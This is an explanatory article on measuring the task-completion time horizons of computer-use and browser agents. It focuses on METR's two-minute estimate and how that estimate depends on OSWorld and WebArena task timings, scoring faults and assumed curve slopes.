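# Time Horizons of Computer-Use and Browser Agents

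## What screen-based agents are and how a task horizon is defined

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, using images of the screen and responding by clicking, typing and scrolling. A browser agent carries out tasks on websites, using screenshots, the page's code, or both. These agents use the same large language models that write programs and answer science questions, but the models have performed much worse on screen-based tasks. In July 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do on their own, estimated the length of the tasks that the best agents could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a person needs to do them. The estimates were roughly 50 to 200 minutes for software and reasoning problems, such as maths contests and science questions, and about two minutes for tasks on a screen or in a browser.

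METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reports that screen horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter than those in the other domains. METR had measured a horizon of about 100 minutes for software that spring, so a ratio of 50 implies a screen horizon of about two minutes. METR warned that the figure for any single benchmark was fairly noisy, and the screen estimates came from only two test suites, OSWorld (mostly desktop applications) and WebArena (websites). It also found that screen horizons were growing about as fast as the others but were roughly two years behind.

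### The agent's loop

A user with a ten-slide presentation open might tell a computer-use agent to duplicate the last two slides. A program around the model, called the harness (METR calls it the "scaffold"), takes a screenshot and passes it to the model with the instruction. The model returns one action, such as scrolling down the strip of thumbnails at the left of the window. The harness performs the scroll, takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. Slides 9 and 10 are now visible, and the model returns a click at a pair of coordinates on the thumbnail of slide 9, then a Shift-click on slide 10 to select both. It then returns the keyboard shortcuts for copy, paste and save. The last screenshot shows twelve slides in the strip, and the model returns a message that it has finished.

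Each turn of observing, deciding and acting is a step, and this job takes about seven steps. A person who knows the program might need fifteen seconds. Even in a task this short, the click meant for slide 9 can land a little low and select slide 10 alone. If the model notices the wrong highlight in the next screenshot, it can click again. If it doesn't, the copy and paste still go through without an error message, and the file ends up with the wrong slides.

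Harnesses differ in what they show the model. A screenshot holds everything a person would see, and every program with a window can supply one. But the model has to work out from the pixels that a certain grey rectangle is the Save button and where its centre is, a skill that researchers call visual grounding. A browser can also supply the DOM, the structured text representation of a page that it holds in memory, where the same button appears as an element with a label. The DOM of a modern page can run to thousands of elements, many of them invisible to the user, and it contains little about anything the page draws as a picture, such as a map. Both browsers and desktop programs can also provide an accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on the screen meant mainly for screen readers and other assistive software. It typically gives each element's role and name, and often its position.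 Its quality depends on the developers of each application, some of whom leave buttons without names.

METR treated WebArena as a test with DOM input and OSWorld as a test with image input, and it found short horizons on both.

An agent's action interface, the set of actions it can take, varies as much as its observations do. With a mouse and keyboard, the agent can in principle do whatever a person can, but it must find the coordinates for every click. With browser commands, it can name an element from the DOM or the accessibility tree ("click element 47") and the browser handles the coordinates. Some harnesses also let the agent write and run code, so a short script can replace a series of clicks. With tool calls, the agent uses ready-made functions supplied by the application's developer or someone else. To duplicate a slide, for example, it only fills in the slide number.

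A text agent works through commands, code and files and does not need to see a screen. It runs the same loop as a screen-based agent, with the output of a command in place of the screenshot. Given the same presentation, it would run a script that opens the file, copies the records of slides 9 and 10, saves the result and counts the slides, which can take two or three steps. The script also has to carry over the links from each slide to its pictures and layout, and if the presentation is open in a window, the program there may later save its old copy over the new one. METR's software tests use text agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, describes a harness that supplies the tools and manages a loop of many steps, up to a limit on time and on text processed.

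### The 50% time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity averaging about five years' experience. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or a researcher's estimate where no usable attempt exists. Looking up simple facts on Wikipedia took one minute, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and rewriting a financial backtesting program to run on a graphics processor took eight hours.

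The agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Longer tasks failed more often. To turn that pattern into one number, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped (logistic) curve for each agent:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log2(h/t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t the human time for the task, h the agent's horizon, and β the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and p is one half, so h is called the 50% horizon.

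Kwa and colleagues wrote the formula with "log" and no base, and the meaning of β depends on the base. METR's cross-domain comparison shows that the base is 2. METR wrote there that a β of 0.25 corresponds to a factor of 1.28 in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) for each doubling of task length. With base 2, doubling t lowers the logarithm by one and so divides the odds by e^β, and e^0.25 is 1.28. Natural logarithms would give a factor of 1.19.

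The average slope on METR's software tasks was roughly 0.6, and e^0.6 is about 1.8, so each doubling of human time divides the odds of success by about 1.8. The table applies this slope to two hypothetical agents with horizons of 2 minutes and 100 minutes. Its percentages are calculated from the formula and are not test results.

| Human time for the task | Agent with a 2-minute horizon | Agent with a 100-minute horizon |
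|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 77% | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 50% | 97% |
| 8 minutes | 23% | 90% |
| 1 hour | 5% | 61% |
| 8 hours | 1% | 20% |

Success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-minute horizon still finishes about one in four eight-minute tasks, and it still fails about one in four tasks that take a person half a minute. The same slope gives the horizon at higher reliability. Odds of 4 to 1, or 80% success, require halving the task length about 2.3 times, which makes tasks about five times shorter. The 80% horizon of a two-minute agent would therefore be about 24 seconds. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons in their data, so the curve holds at that reliability too.

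Time horizons are useful only if the time a task takes humans is a good guide to how hard it is for an AI system, and for some kinds of work it is a poor one. For questions about videos, METR used the video's length as the task length. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for clips under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from this gradual decline would put its horizon above 1,000 minutes, a number with little meaning. METR left video out of its main results under a rule that dropped any benchmark where more than half the models had a slope below 0.25. It could not properly apply this rule to the screen-based benchmarks because it lacked task-level results. Where it had only an overall score, it used the slope of 0.6 from software tasks, and it listed task-level data for OSWorld and WebArena first among its future experiments.

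Even for software tasks, difficulty for AI systems does not rise with human completion time as smoothly as the formula implies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, and rose nearly in a straight line elsewhere. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten. If screen tasks behave the same way, which Fithian did not test, a fifty-fold gap overstates how much more capable an agent with a two-minute horizon would have to become, because difficulty would hardly rise until the 30-minute mark.

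The human completion times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's software analysis to allow for this. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons changed more. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people shifts them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raises them by 28 to 47%. If the screen and software horizons were each off by a factor of 2.3, in the directions that narrow the gap between them, a fifty-fold gap would still be more than nine-fold. The screen estimates rest on weaker data, though, and could be off by more than that.

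### Software horizons as the yardstick

In its January 2026 revision of the software measurements, METR estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 121 for OpenAI's o3, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. These values are approximate because the Opus 4.5 estimate had a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes and METR corrected a fitting error in March. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

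With that entry METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite. Estimating the curve's midpoint requires failures as well as successes, and the suite has few tasks that the newest models cannot do. The January version had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. In November 2026 METR published its next round of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. It also adds more open-ended tasks, on which models remain weaker than on coding.

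### What a horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the software tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. Developers of screen-based agents report running time separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation on OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld, in which that model scores 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A horizon can't be determined from these running times because they don't show how long the tasks take a person.

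An agent also won't necessarily succeed on every task as long as its horizon, or even have a 50% chance on each one. METR examined a GPT-5 agent, which it then rated at 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's overall success rate on tasks near the fitted 50% point can also differ from 50%. The critique *How to game the METR plot* cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose original horizon was 59 minutes although it passed about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. It failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the fitted horizon.

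The measured horizon also changes with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the company's estimates of how often its agents complete internal research tasks unaided. In October 2026 the estimate was 46% for tasks of two to four hours, well below what a 16-hour horizon would suggest, though the models and the method of judging differ from METR's. Across types of research work, the rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

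A task's length also depends on whose time is measured. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, and METR advises readers to picture a new hire or a freelancer with little context. METR also counts a task as long only if people can't easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task. By the same reasoning, copying 200 invoices into a web form might take a clerk all day, but it counts as a task of a minute or two when measuring a browser agent's horizon.

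## OSWorld and WebArena: tasks, human times and scoring faults

METR derived its two-minute horizon estimate from existing human times and agent scores for OSWorld and WebArena, without running new experiments. Any mistake in either suite's tasks, timings or scoring therefore affects the estimate.

### OSWorld

OSWorld is a set of 369 tasks on a working desktop that runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, report that nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building it, mostly from questions and instructions they found on forums, tutorial sites and video courses. The tasks use free programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite, the GIMP image editor and the VLC media player, and 101 of them involve more than one program. Thirty tasks are deliberately impossible, usually because the user wants a feature that the program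 doesn't have, and the agent passes these by declaring the task infeasible.

Most of the tasks are small, like the slide-duplicating job described earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites a count by Abhyankar and colleagues of the fewest clicks, keystrokes and text entries each task needs. The median is six. About 12% of tasks need more than 20, and only 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, which needs 104 actions, is to mark students' multiple-choice exams against an answer key and enter the scores in a spreadsheet.

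Another task starts with a spreadsheet open at 260% zoom. The test software loads a saved snapshot of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that testers can reset at will), downloads the file and opens it. The user says the cells are too big to click on and asks the agent to "zoom out a little bit". The agent receives a screenshot, the accessibility tree or both, and replies with short lines of Python that move the mouse or press keys. It might click on the zoom slider, see in the next screenshot that the sheet now fits the window, and return the special action DONE. The test software then extracts the relevant part of the machine's final state and passes it to a checking function, which here checks only whether the zoom level has gone down, regardless of how the agent did it. Epoch AI found that an agent could shrink the sheet to an unusable 10% and still pass.

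OSWorld uses 134 different checking functions to score its 369 tasks. Some of them can give partial credit, so a reported "success rate" is not strictly the share of tasks an agent finished.

Xie and colleagues timed computer science students on every task. The students had basic computer skills but had never used the programs or seen the tasks. They succeeded on 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 111.94 seconds, and many tasks took 15 minutes or more. The table shows how success varied with task length for the students and for an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4V and saw screenshots with numbered boxes drawn over the buttons and fields.

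| Human time for the task | Share of tasks | Students' success | GPT-4V agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 28.7% | 84.9% | 16.8% |
| 1 to 3 minutes | 40.1% | 81.1% | 13.1% |
| Over 3 minutes | 30.2% | 49.6% | 4.6% |

The agent failed more often on longer tasks, as a time horizon estimate requires. But a horizon is measured in the time a skilled person takes, and these students were learning the software as they went. Epoch AI suspects that inexperience explains many of the longest times, for example in GIMP. Skilled users would be faster, and the horizon formula depends only on the ratio of the horizon to the human time. If they needed half as long for every task, the same agent scores would give half the horizon.

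### WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests browser agents on working copies of websites that testers run on their own machines. It includes an online shop, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit, a GitLab site for hosting code and the back office of an online store, all filled with data from their real counterparts. It also provides a map, a copy of Wikipedia, a calculator and a notepad. Because nothing depends on the live internet, the pages don't change between tests, no site blocks the agent as a robot, and a script can reset everything to its starting state.

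WebArena's developers made its 812 tasks from 241 templates by swapping in different names and details. Tasks from the same template can differ a lot in difficulty. For example, one template produced both a task to fork (copy) a single code project, metaseq, and a task to fork all of Facebook's projects, which requires repeating the job many times.

In one WebArena task, the user wants to post a question on the forum about whether a car is necessary in New York. At each step the agent receives the page's address, the list of open tabs and the content of the current page, as a screenshot, the DOM or the accessibility tree. Zhou and colleagues gave their own agents the accessibility tree with a number in front of every element. An agent could press "Add to Cart" by writing "click [1582]", so it needed no visual grounding. When the agent stops, the checking script looks up the newest post on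 the forum and tests whether its address belongs to the New York section and whether its text contains "a car in NYC".

In other tasks the agent must find information, such as when the user last bought shampoo, and the script compares its answer with a reference. Depending on the task, the answer must match exactly, contain certain words or have the same meaning, as judged by GPT-4. If the information isn't on the sites, as with the shop's phone number, the correct answer is "N/A".

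Zhou and colleagues asked five graduate students to do one WebArena task from each of 170 templates. The students succeeded on 78.24% of the tasks and took 110 seconds on average. Xie and colleagues sampled 100 WebArena tasks to compare with their own, and found a median time of 35.38 seconds and a success rate of 88%. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because a few slow tasks can pull an average well above a median and the two groups used different people and different tasks. METR took its times from WebArena's publicly available recordings, or traces, of people doing the tasks, rather than from either study.

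### How scores rose

In April 2024 the best agent on OSWorld scored 12.24%, using GPT-4 and a text version of the accessibility tree, without screenshots. The best agent with only screenshots used Gemini Pro Vision and scored 5.80%. An agent that declared every task infeasible would have scored about 8%, because 30 of the 369 tasks are infeasible. Scores this low are therefore very weak evidence of how long a task an agent can handle.

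Scores rose quickly over the next year. OpenAI reported about 38% for its Computer-Using Agent, which works from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, Ho (2025) reported that ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5 had the top score in May 2025, at 42.5%, and expected scores above 85% by the end of that year.

In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, released a repaired version called OSWorld-Verified and began running submitted agents itself. Its results separate single models from agentic frameworks, which XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*, the project's home page, defines as workflows built around one or more models, commonly with one model planning and another finding the place to click. Most of the leading frameworks also let the agent run code. The table gives the best verified scores for single models and for frameworks at four dates. The scores come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified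 Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results made on 7 August 2026. The single models in the table worked from screenshots, without an accessibility tree or a separate channel for code.

| Date | Best single model | Best framework |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | 43.9% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 60.8% (CoACT-1) |
| End of December 2025 | 62.9% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 72.6% (Agent S3, ten attempts per task) |
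| End of April 2026 | 80.4% (Holo3) | 78.3% (OpenAPA) |
| 7 August 2026 | 86.0% (Claude Fable 5) | 90.2% (Intelligence-Indeed Agent) |

Ho's forecast came true about seven months late, at least on the verified list. The frameworks' lead shrank from 17 points to about four over the year, and disappeared for a while in spring 2026. Part of their earlier lead came from making several attempts at each task. Agent S3 with GPT-5 averaged 62.6% with one attempt per task, but 69.9% when it made ten and picked one. A 50% horizon is based on the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so 62.6% is the right figure for estimating it.

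Agents are also allowed more steps than before. Xie and colleagues stopped every agent after 15 steps, but the leading results of 2026 come from runs of up to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. Comparing the 12% of 2024 with the 86% of 2026 therefore exaggerates how much the models themselves improved. Small differences between neighbouring entries also mean little, because Yutori lists most of them with a single run, and Holo3's two runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points.

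The leading agents now score well above the students' 72.36%. This is weak evidence that agents outperform people, because the students didn't know the software and attempted the tasks before they were repaired. With little room left for scores to improve, XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of roughly 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

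WebArena's scores have risen more slowly. The best agent of Zhou and colleagues, which used GPT-4, scored 14.41% in 2023. When the prompt also told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and scored 11.70%. OpenAI later reported 58.1% for its Computer-Using Agent, which had to work out where to click from screenshots. In March 2026, CodeFuse AI's OpAgent had the top score, 71.6%, on the WebArena leaderboard run by Steel.dev, a company that sells browser tools for agents. That is still a little below the graduate students' 78%.

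### Tasks that need little use of the screen

Epoch AI audited OSWorld after the repair, when the best scores were just under 70%. One auditor inspected every task in the usual 361-task version, which leaves out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. The other checked a random sample, and the published percentages reflect how often the two agreed.

About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, where a user types commands. In one of these, LibreOffice Writer has frozen and the user wants to force it to quit from the command line. Another 30% normally involve a lot of clicking, much of which an agent can replace with a Python script. One such task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. Once the agent knows which file is open, it can do this with a few lines of code. Epoch AI also saw agents work this way when their harness gave them no tool for running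 code. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, installed two Python libraries for handling spreadsheets and tables to extract contact details from a set of documents.

These shortcuts make an agent's score overstate its skill with a screen. Suppose an agent scores 70% overall and passes 95% of the 45% of tasks where code helps. It must then pass only about half of the remaining tasks, which depend on the screen. If every task took a person two minutes, the slope of 0.6 that METR assumed would turn the 70% into a horizon of about five minutes, but the screen-dependent tasks alone would give about two minutes. The success rates in this example are invented because Epoch AI did not measure how often agents take the shortcuts. The example is also simplified, since scripts replace only part of the screen work in the 30%.

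Whether these tasks belong in the test depends on its purpose. Using a terminal is a form of computer use, and someone who wants a frozen program closed doesn't care how the agent does it. But the 2025 comparison used OSWorld as a test of visual computer use and set it against software tasks done by text agents. If nearly half of OSWorld's tasks suit text agents, that comparison understates the gap between visual computer use and software work.

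### Faulty instructions and checks

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours checking the OSWorld tasks in four rounds before the first release. Over the next 15 months, it still collected about 300 reports of problems from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them.

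Many of the problems were checks that rejected correct work. In a task to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, the check failed agents over the spacing of the empty line between them, although either spacing was reasonable. Other checks rejected spreadsheet formulas that differed from the reference but gave the same result. The task's developers had marked customising the background of VS Code, a code editor, as impossible because the program has no such option, but agents found an extension that did it. The team widened the checks to accept several solutions, allowed some variation in colours and stopped penalising details such as a missing dollar sign.

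Some tasks could also break before the agent did anything. In one, the user wants a picture inserted at the cursor's position in a document. The set-up script pressed the Down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. On a slow computer, the word processor hadn't finished loading by then, so the key presses had no effect and the task started with the cursor in the wrong place. XLANG Lab made the set-up wait for programs to load and moved the tests to rented cloud computers, where all agents could run under the same conditions.

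The repaired version still had serious errors in about 10% of its tasks, according to Epoch AI. One task is to calculate a price from a table. Its reference answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In a car-hire task, the user mentions only the dates, but the check also requires pick-up and return at noon. Epoch AI considers this error rate about normal for AI benchmarks.

A larger group of instructions is merely ambiguous. In one task, the agent must align the first text box on three slides to the right, centre and left respectively. This could mean moving the boxes or aligning the text inside them, and the two auditors disagreed about whether the wording was clear enough. An agent that can do both may still fail because it guessed the wrong meaning. Epoch AI infers from the students' 72% success rate that ambiguity affects at most 28% of the tasks.

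Checks that reject correct work cap the score, and their effect on the horizon grows as agents approach that cap. The table compares the horizon calculated from the raw score with the horizon calculated after excluding tasks that are impossible to pass. The calculations assume that 10% of tasks are impossible, every task takes a person two minutes, and the slope is 0.6.

| Reported score | Horizon from the raw score | Horizon without the unpassable tasks |
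|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 60% | 3.2 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 86% | 16 minutes | 69 minutes |

In mid-2025, when scores were around 40%, faulty checks of this kind would hardly have affected the estimated horizon. At the scores of August 2026, they could change it by a factor of four. The true effect is probably smaller, since some of the errors that Epoch AI found, such as the one in the zoom task, raise the horizon by letting agents pass without doing the task properly. Still, a score of 86% on tasks this short doesn't give a reliable horizon, because the estimate depends mostly on what causes the failures in the other 14%.

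WebArena had similar faults. *WebArena Verified* reports an audit of all 812 tasks, which corrected misaligned checks and clarified ambiguous instructions. On the one agent tested, the new version reduced false negatives (correct work marked as failure) by about 11%. According to ServiceNow's software guide, *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, agents now return their answers in a fixed format, and the software converts dates, amounts and names to a standard form before comparing them, so "Jan" and "January" count as the same month. GPT-4 no longer judges any answers. The new version also fails agents that open the right page but never report the information the user wanted, which the original could pass.

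Other researchers have responded by using fewer tasks. *WebArena-Lite* is a selection of 165 tasks that its makers checked for quality. *WebATLAS* (2025) justifies using it by arguing that many of the original tasks are impossible, since people could do only 78% of them. That reads too much into the human score, because Zhou and colleagues found from the recordings that half of the failures came from people who misread the task, gave an incomplete answer or left the job half done.

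### Tasks that change over time

Measuring a trend in time horizons requires the same tasks at every date, but OSWorld's tasks have kept changing. About 10% of them rely on live websites. In one, the agent must use TripAdvisor to find the cheapest hotel in New York for the coming weekend, and the checking script looks for items at exact positions in the page's code. Epoch AI notes that a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable. XLANG Lab ran into many such cases. Speedtest.net removed the export button that one task depended on, Budget.com began to require proof that visitors were human, and reservation dates passed. Such changes lower the score of an unchanged agent.

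Repairs usually move scores in the opposite direction. XLANG Lab says that, to keep scores comparable, it mainly modified the checks and reworded tasks only when absolutely necessary. Epoch AI, however, found that the July 2025 release had updated most of the instructions as well as the checks, and that another 10% or so of the instructions had changed since then. Neither source reports how much the repair affected the scores of an unchanged agent. If it lifted an agent from 40% to 50%, the agent's horizon under the simple model above would rise by 60%, which would look like three to five months of progress at a doubling time of four to seven months.

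Different testers can also get different scores on the same benchmark. XLANG Lab complained that research groups kept their own copies of OSWorld and that some had altered tasks to get higher scores. When the lab ran the preview version of OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent in July 2025, its best result was 31.3%, about seven points below the roughly 38% that OpenAI had reported. The settings or the model may have differed, so the gap doesn't show that either figure was wrong.

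WebArena avoids most of this because it hosts its own sites, but its variants now need care too. The hard subset of WebArena Verified has 137 tasks in the paper's abstract and 258 in the software's guide.

METR published its screen horizons on 14 July 2025, and OSWorld-Verified appeared on 28 July. The two-minute estimate therefore comes from the original OSWorld tasks and leaderboard scores that predate XLANG Lab's verified runs.

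## How the two-minute horizon of 2025 was calculated

METR's usual method needs pass-or-fail results on individual tasks, but for OSWorld and WebArena it had only each agent's overall score on a public leaderboard. An overall score doesn't show whether an agent failed mostly on long tasks or on short ones. METR therefore assumed a rate at which success falls with task length and used it to calculate the horizon from the overall score.

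### From an overall score to a horizon

Thomas Kwa, a co-author of METR's original horizon study, wrote the July 2025 comparison. It covers nine existing benchmarks, from maths contests to self-driving cars. Each needed public scores for many leading agents and some estimate of how long its tasks take people.

For OSWorld, METR divided each human time published by Xie and colleagues by 0.7236, the students' success rate. The result is the average total time people would spend if one after another tried a task until somebody succeeded. At that success rate it takes 1.38 attempts on average, so the median time rises from 112 seconds to 155. METR used the same factor for every task, although the students failed about half of the tasks that took over three minutes and fewer than a fifth of the rest.

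METR made no such correction to the times in WebArena's recordings, although people failed some of those tasks too. It also didn't correct the times for its own software tasks, because many of the professionals failed for reasons that don't apply to AI models, such as lack of expertise or effort. METR notes that this may bias software horizons downwards compared with other domains. The correction lengthens OSWorld horizons by 38% and doesn't change software horizons, so it makes the gap between the two look smaller.

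METR then needed a slope, β, and used 0.6, the average on its software tasks. With the human times, the overall score and the slope in place, the horizon is the only unknown left in this equation:

s = (1/N) · Σ 1 / (1 + exp(−β · log2(h/tᵢ)))

Here s is the agent's score, N the number of tasks, tᵢ the corrected human time for task i, and h the horizon. The right-hand side is the average success rate the curve predicts across all tasks. It rises with h, so a binary search can find the value of h at which it equals s. METR's version of the curve also has a term for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, which is zero for questions without answer options.

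### A worked example

The following calculation is a simplified illustration, and its results are not METR's. It assumes that every OSWorld task takes a person 155 seconds and uses a score of 42%, close to the 42.5% that Ho gave as the top leaderboard score in May 2025.

A guess of 80 seconds for the horizon predicts a score of 36%, which is too low, and a guess of 118 seconds predicts 44%, which is too high. Halfway between them, 99 seconds predicts 40%, and the next guess, 108 seconds, predicts 42%. Because all the tasks have the same length in this example, rearranging the equation also gives the answer directly:

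h = t · 2^(ln(s/(1−s)) / β)

At a score of 42%, the odds of success are 0.42/0.58, or 0.72, and their natural logarithm is −0.323. Dividing by 0.6 gives −0.538, so the horizon is about half a doubling shorter than the tasks. Two to the power of −0.538 is 0.69, and multiplying this by the task length of 155 seconds gives a horizon of 107 seconds.

Real OSWorld tasks vary a great deal in length, but at this score the variation hardly affects the horizon. If Xie and colleagues' three groups of tasks (under one minute, one to three minutes, and longer) typically take 35, 105 and 400 seconds, the horizon with METR's correction is 102 seconds. Correcting each group by the students' success rate on that group, instead of by the overall rate, gives 100 seconds. Omitting the correction matters more, because it shortens the human times and every horizon shrinks in proportion. The single-length example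 would then give 77 seconds.

### How much depends on the slope

The same score of 42% gives a horizon of 73 seconds with a slope of 0.3, and 124 seconds with a slope of 1. The longest of the three estimates is only 1.7 times the shortest, so a wrong slope could not have changed the estimate much for an agent at this level. The table repeats the calculation for other scores, again treating every task as 155 seconds long.

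| Score | Horizon if β = 0.3 | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.5 seconds | 15 seconds | 39 seconds |
| 42% | 73 seconds | 107 seconds | 124 seconds |
| 50% | 155 seconds | 155 seconds | 155 seconds |
| 72% | 23 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 86% | 171 minutes | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |

At a score of 50%, the log odds are zero, so the horizon equals the length of the tasks whatever the slope. The further the score is from 50%, the more the slope matters. Dividing the log odds by the slope gives the number of doublings between the task length and the horizon, so halving the slope doubles that number. At a score of 42%, halving the slope puts the horizon about one doubling below the task length instead of half of one. At 86%, it puts the horizon six doublings above the task length instead of three, which makes the horizon eight times longer. For this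 reason, METR warned that the method can produce large errors far from a benchmark's median task length, and recommended it only where more detailed results are missing.

The estimated speed of progress also depends on the slope. OSWorld's top score rose from about 12% in spring 2024 to about 42% in spring 2025. With a slope of 0.6, that is 2.8 doublings of the horizon, or one every 4.3 months. The same scores imply a doubling every 2.2 months with a slope of 0.3, and every 7.2 months with a slope of 1.

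This weakens a defence that works well for software. Kwa and colleagues trust their growth rate more than any single model's horizon, because a suite with unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon together. Errors in OSWorld's human times have a similar effect. If the students all took twice as long as skilled users, correcting for this would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. An error in the assumed slope, however, would change the doubling time.

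### Evidence for a slope of 0.6

METR tested the shortcut on its own software tasks, where it had complete results. The horizons it calculated from overall scores were always within a factor of two of the originals, and usually within 25%, which shows that missing task-level detail causes little error. But the slope of 0.6 came from those same software tasks, so the test could not show whether 0.6 is right for computer-use tasks.

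Using a single slope for every agent is easier to justify. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted models' performance on groups of software tasks left out of the fit. The curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best, ahead of the usual curve with a separate slope for each. (That analysis uses natural logarithms, so a slope of 0.6 per doubling becomes about 0.87.) This suggests that borrowing an average slope within one kind of work may even reduce noise.

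The slope varies a lot between kinds of work. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, METR found a slope much steeper than 0.6. When it applied the shortcut anyway, the high overall score of OpenAI's o4-mini produced a far longer horizon than the detailed results supported, and the trend looked too fast. Success on video questions, by contrast, hardly fell with length.

The slope can even change within one benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, longer questions were clearly harder for the older GPT-4 Turbo but only slightly harder for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of them correctly. METR concluded that it could not reliably measure horizons for models near the top of that benchmark. If the same is true of OSWorld, a slope that suited the agents of 2025 would be too steep for agents that pass most of the tasks.

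METR's rule of leaving out benchmarks where most models have a slope below 0.25 would catch such cases, but METR could not apply it to the screen benchmarks without task-level results. A horizon calculated at a slope that low mostly reflects small errors in the score. At a slope of 0.25, tasks would have to be 47 times shorter for an agent's success rate to rise from 50% to 80%, compared with five times shorter at a slope of 0.6. A score of 86% on OSWorld's 155-second tasks would imply a horizon of 6.6 hours at the 0.25 slope, far longer than any task in the benchmark.

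Xie and colleagues published one set of results by task length, for a GPT-4V agent. Its success rate fell from 16.8% on the shortest group of OSWorld tasks to 4.6% on the longest. If the three groups typically take 35, 105 and 400 seconds, as assumed above, the slope over the whole range is about 0.4, which is above METR's cut-off. That slope would put the horizon for a score of 42% at 88 seconds.

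This is thin evidence. The agent had roughly 18, 19 and 5 successes in the three groups, and the slope between the shortest and middle groups is only about 0.2. The 15-step limit, which Xie and colleagues considered enough for most tasks, also made it impossible to complete any task that needed more steps. Such tasks are likely to be among the longest, so the limit probably made the slope look steeper than it was.

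Faulty tasks have the opposite effect. A check that rejects correct work fails agents on short tasks as well as long ones, which flattens the curve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on software tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the curve became much steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better.

The logistic shape of the curve is also an assumption. METR mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that an agent's success rate should fall exponentially with task length if the number of steps it has to get through grows with that length. In the simplified example, an exponential curve through a score of 42% gives a horizon of 124 seconds. The choice of curve, like the choice of slope, makes much more difference at high scores. For a score of 86%, switching to the exponential curve reduces the horizon from 21 minutes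 to 12.

### The size of the published gap

METR gave three different sizes for the gap in the same post. The summary gives a range of 40 to 100 times, and the list of observations gives about 50 times for March 2025, both covering OSWorld and WebArena. In the conclusion, OSWorld tasks are still about 100 times shorter than coding or maths tasks. Kwa had also found a gap of about 100 times in a preliminary comparison of fewer domains, which included OSWorld but not WebArena.

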